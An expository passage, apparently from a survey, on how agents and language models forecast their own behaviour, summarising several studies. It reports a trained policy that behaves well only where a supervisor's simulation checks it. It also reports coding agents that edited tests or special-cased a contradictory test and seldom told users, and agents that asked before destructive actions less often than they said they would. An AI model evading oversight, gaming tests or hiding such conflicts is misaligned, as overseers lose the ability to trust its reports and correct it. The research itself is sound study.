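To predict a resolute agent, an outsider has to know which plan it adopted. On the third Saturday, the resolute and naive filmgoers have the same preferences and options, but the resolute one waits while the naive one uses her coupon. Once an outsider knows the plan, the resolute agent is the easiest of the three to predict, unless it meets a situation that its plan doesn't cover.

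### Forecasting an agent by simulating it

Langlois and Everitt built a small environment in which a supervisor forecasts a program's behavior by simulating it. The program chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but one time in ten it is sent to the other setting. In either setting, it can do the task properly or exploit a flaw in the scoring. Doing the task properly earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 point in simulation and 3 in reality. Whenever the program enters reality, the supervisor checks what the program's policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor makes the program abort the real task, and the program loses 3 points.

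| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploits | tries to exploit, has to abort | −2.6 |
| Ordinary SARSA | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit, has to abort | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | works properly | exploits | 2.7 |

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs, so anyone who had seen a few runs could predict the rest. But the supervisor's forecasting method failed against evolution strategies, because the policy with the highest reward behaves well only where the supervisor looks. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning is arguably preferable despite its low reward, because it makes the flaw in the scoring obvious.

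A policy of working properly in both places would earn 1.8 and also pass the check. So a supervisor who sees good behaviour in simulation can't tell whether the agent's policy is honest or only fits the test.

### More than one correct self-forecast

An agent on the prediction view must forecast its own actions, and sometimes more than one forecast would be correct. Suppose Professor Procrastinate writes the review with probability 0.9 if she expects to write it and 0.1 if she doesn't, perhaps because she sets time aside only when she thinks she will use it.

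If she expects to write, accepting is worth 15 × 0.9 − 5 = 8.5, so she accepts and usually turns out to be right. If she doesn't expect to write, accepting is worth −3.5, so she declines and never tests her forecast. Testing it wouldn't help her, because if an editor talked her into accepting while she still distrusted herself, she would stall nine times out of ten and her record would match her forecast.

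Since accuracy doesn't favor either forecast, she can therefore choose the one that leads to a better result. Expecting to write leads to 8.5, while declining gives her 4. If she is free to decide what she will believe, as Velleman thinks people often are, she should expect to write. If her expectations follow her record, she needs something else to raise them, such as finishing a few easier reviews.

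An outsider who knows all her habits, but not what she expects of herself, similarly can't tell whether her chance of writing is 0.9 or 0.1. If he tells her his forecast and she trusts him, he may also make it come true.

She has two stable forecasts only because her behaviour changes sharply with her expectations. Suppose instead that her chance of writing rises steadily, from 0.1 when she is sure she won't write to 0.9 when she is sure she will. If she starts with a forecast of 0.9, her chance of writing is 0.82. If she lowers her forecast to 0.82, her chance falls to about 0.76. Repeating this moves her forecast towards 0.5, the only forecast that would match her chance of writing. She would stop accepting before she reached it, because accepting is worth less than declining once her forecast falls below 0.6.

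### No correct self-forecast

In other cases, every forecast an agent could make gives it a reason to do something else. This happens to Langlois and Everitt's program with three options, because its supervisor replaces the third option with a loss of 2 only if the program is certain to choose it.

Let α be the probability that the program chooses the third option, and suppose that it otherwise chooses the first, which ends the task for 2. The third option pays 1 and repeats the choice, so with a discount factor of 0.9 it is worth the following whenever α is less than 1:

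(2.8 − 1.8α) / (1 − 0.9α)

The third option is worth 2.8 if α is 0, about 3.5 if α is 0.5, and close to 10 if α is just below 1. For any α below 1, this is more than the 2 from the first option, so the program has a reason to choose the third option every time. But when α is exactly 1, the third option's value drops to −0.8, which is less than 2. The equations for an agent that predicts its own modified actions therefore have no solution.

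On the choice view, the program ignores the supervisor, always picks the third option and gets −2. The commitment view doesn't fully solve the problem either. A policy with α = 0.9 earns about 5.8 on average and one with α = 0.99 earns about 9.3, but one with α = 1 earns −2. For any α below 1, some higher α below 1 earns a little more, so no policy is best, although a designer would probably be happy with 0.99.

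The supervisor's sudden reaction causes the problem. If, whenever the program chose the third option, the supervisor replaced it with probability α, the program would have a stable forecast at an α of about 0.47, where the first and third options are both worth 2. An outsider could predict how often the program would choose each option, but not which it would choose on a particular occasion.

### Models that expect to play badly

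A program that learned by watching others may predict that its own later moves will repeat their mistakes. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied models that learn to predict recorded games and then play by predicting what a winning player would do next.

In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player chooses afterwards. Every other sequence loses.

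Suppose a model learns to copy the winners among players who choose at random. Players who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because they need two more diamonds and usually don't choose them. Players who start with a heart win half the time, so two thirds of the winners started with a heart, and the model does the same two thirds of the time. But if the model started with a diamond, it would go on to choose two more and win, because every winner who started that way did so.

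Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. The model treats its first move as evidence that a poor player will make the later ones, whereas in self-delusion a model treats its own action as evidence about hidden facts. A larger model or more records of the same players wouldn't help, because the model already predicts those players perfectly.

Retraining the model on its own winning games helps. In the card game, the chance that it starts with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9, as its records fill up with games in which it played the later rounds well. Douglas and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy in tasks with a fixed number of steps and a win or loss at the end, as long as the model initially gives every action some probability.

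They also tested this with noughts and crosses. A small model learned from all 255,168 possible games and then played to win against an opponent who moved at random. A win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5. They retrained it twice on 10,000 of its own games and averaged the results of four repetitions:

| | Score going first | Score going second | Incoherence going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.713 | 0.615 | 4.48 |
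| Retrained once | 0.823 | 0.678 | 4.05 |
| Retrained twice | 0.833 | 0.683 | 4.63 |

The last column measures how much the model's play when it is trying to win differs from its forecast of play in general. This gap didn't shrink steadily, although the theory predicts only that it disappears in the long run. Retraining made the model play better, but the experiment therefore doesn't show that a better self-forecast was the reason. The model may simply have learned more about beating a random opponent.

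Douglas and colleagues argue that retraining language models on their own output, which developers of AI assistants already do, should reduce the problem. They also suggest that developers could deliberately leave the problem in place, so that a powerful model underrates its ability to carry out complex plans.

### Language models forecasting their own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model can predict its own answers. They asked a model about the answer it would give to a hypothetical prompt, such as what the answer's second character would be or whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking option. The model had to reply without first reasoning in writing. They then gave it the actual prompt and compared its answer with its prediction. The baseline was the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer to that type of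 question.

Before any special training, the models did about as well as this baseline. After training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o's accuracy on new datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. To check whether this came from self-knowledge, Binder and colleagues also trained models to predict each other:

| Predictor | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
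| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o was the stronger model overall, but it predicted Llama much worse than Llama predicted itself. More examples didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35%. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers. Without further training in self-prediction, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

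The models did worse on tasks that are more like planning. They couldn't beat the baseline when the answer they had to predict was long, such as a story whose main character they had to name in advance. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model forecasts an answer by working it out internally, which is feasible only for short answers. Llama predicted whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" with 74.5% accuracy, against a baseline of 50%. But GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy.

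More recent models have some of this self-knowledge without special training. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) tested models on four tasks, two of which required a forecast. In one, the model predicted which word it would write at a given position, up to the tenth. In the other, it predicted without reasoning which side of an ethical dilemma it would take after reasoning. In the remaining tasks, it had to identify which question had led to one of its answers and guess a secret word from its own clues. Across the tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). GPT-5.2's forecasts for the dilemmas were also closer to its eventual choices than its answers were when it had to choose immediately.

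### Forecasting how often they will do something

A planner usually needs to know how it tends to behave across many situations, which is harder than forecasting one short answer. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this with 12 models and nine evaluations of behaviour such as giving in to pushback, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. They measured how often each model behaved in these ways in different situations and compared those rates with several forecasts. In the table, 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is no correlation.

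| Who makes the forecast, and from what | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, from its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| A different model, from the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, from the exact questions, but about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, from the exact questions, about themselves | 0.35 |
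| No forecast, just the average behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

A model's forecast of itself was no better than its forecast of AI agents in general, and the best predictor was the measured behaviour of other models. But models working from a description predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Frontier models' self-reports were not significantly better than smaller models'.

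The models differed most in two evaluations of customer-service tasks with tools, so there was more for each model to know about itself there. But even when the models saw the exact opening of each task, their forecasts of their own behavior had correlations of only 0.11 and 0.22 with what they actually did. This may be partly because they couldn't see how the rest of the conversation would go.

These findings are compatible with those of Binder and colleagues. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can access its answer to one prompt because it computes that answer when it reads the prompt, but it never computes how often it behaves a certain way across hundreds of prompts. Even if language models act by predicting themselves, it doesn't follow that they have an accurate view of their habits, since predicting the next word well doesn't require one.

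Training a model on its own record can also change the behaviour it is learning to predict. After Blandfort and Pawar trained four models this way, the models were better at forecasting the recorded behaviour, but those forecasts partly described what the models used to do. A developer could measure the new behaviour and train again, but as with the professor's forecasts, this process might settle on one of several answers or never settle.

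### What models say and what they do as agents

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model's answers about imagined situations are poor evidence of what it will do when it has tools and a task to finish. Similarly, a person who says he would risk his life to disarm a kidnapper might not do it.

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) compared what models said they would do with what they did. They first gave seven models workplace dilemmas with an honest option and a shortcut, such as marking a failing test as skipped. When the models answered as themselves, they chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 cases. Five of the models then worked on 20 coding tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass every test. For example, a function had to ignore punctuation when checking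 for palindromes, but one test expected it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Ozer and Nti counted it as cheating if a model edited the tests or wrote code to satisfy the contradictory one.

| Model | Cheated in |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had never chosen a shortcut in the dilemmas. The three models that cheated recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of episodes, but clearly told the user about it in only 27%.

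The instructions may explain some of this. The models were told to follow the specification, but they were also told that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence giving the specification priority, none of the seven models cheated in 280 further episodes. An outsider could therefore have predicted these agents' behavior better from the wording of the task than from what the agents said about shortcuts.

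*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) found a similar gap in how often models check with the user. Ten models judged whether an agent should go ahead with a proposed action, such as permanently deleting a file, or ask first. They then received 48 of the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked less often when acting than when judging, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The judgements weren't strictly self-forecasts, because the models were assessing an action someone else had proposed. They also varied with the format of the question, which changed how often one model chose to act by up to 52.5 percentage points.

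A promise that an agent usually keeps can still be useless as a forecast. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models expressed a strong commitment to their rules in every run, then broke them under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. The models kept their promises about 95% of the time, but an operator who assumed that every run would go well would have been right just as often. Because the models promised in every run, an operator could not use the promises to predict which runs would fail.

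### Whether self-knowledge helps other people

An agent that forecasts itself well isn't necessarily easier for others to forecast. It may withhold or misreport its forecasts, and Naphade and colleagues warn that a model that can predict its own output may be able to evade monitoring.

Training a model to predict itself could also make it more predictable by making its answers less varied. Binder and colleagues checked for this by selecting prompts on which the trained and untrained models' answers were about equally varied, and the self-prediction advantage remained. GPT-4o also predicted Llama poorly after Llama's self-prediction training, with the 31.8% accuracy shown in the table.

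A model can pass on some of what it knows by explaining its answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to make a judgement, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain it. Other models then predicted what the first model would say about a slightly different case, with and without seeing the explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement in accuracy the explanation achieved. An explanation that raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, achieved a third of the possible 30 points.

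By this measure, explanations achieved between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement. Part of that came from self-knowledge, since a model's own explanation did 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points better than one from another model that had given the same answer. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car run over four men instead of swerving into four women and explained that it preferred not to intervene, but it chose to swerve when the men and women changed places.

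*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such benefit on a different set of tasks. Explanations from two Qwen models didn't help five other models predict the Qwen models' behaviour. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the trained models' accounts of what would change their behaviour were confident and specific but often wrong.
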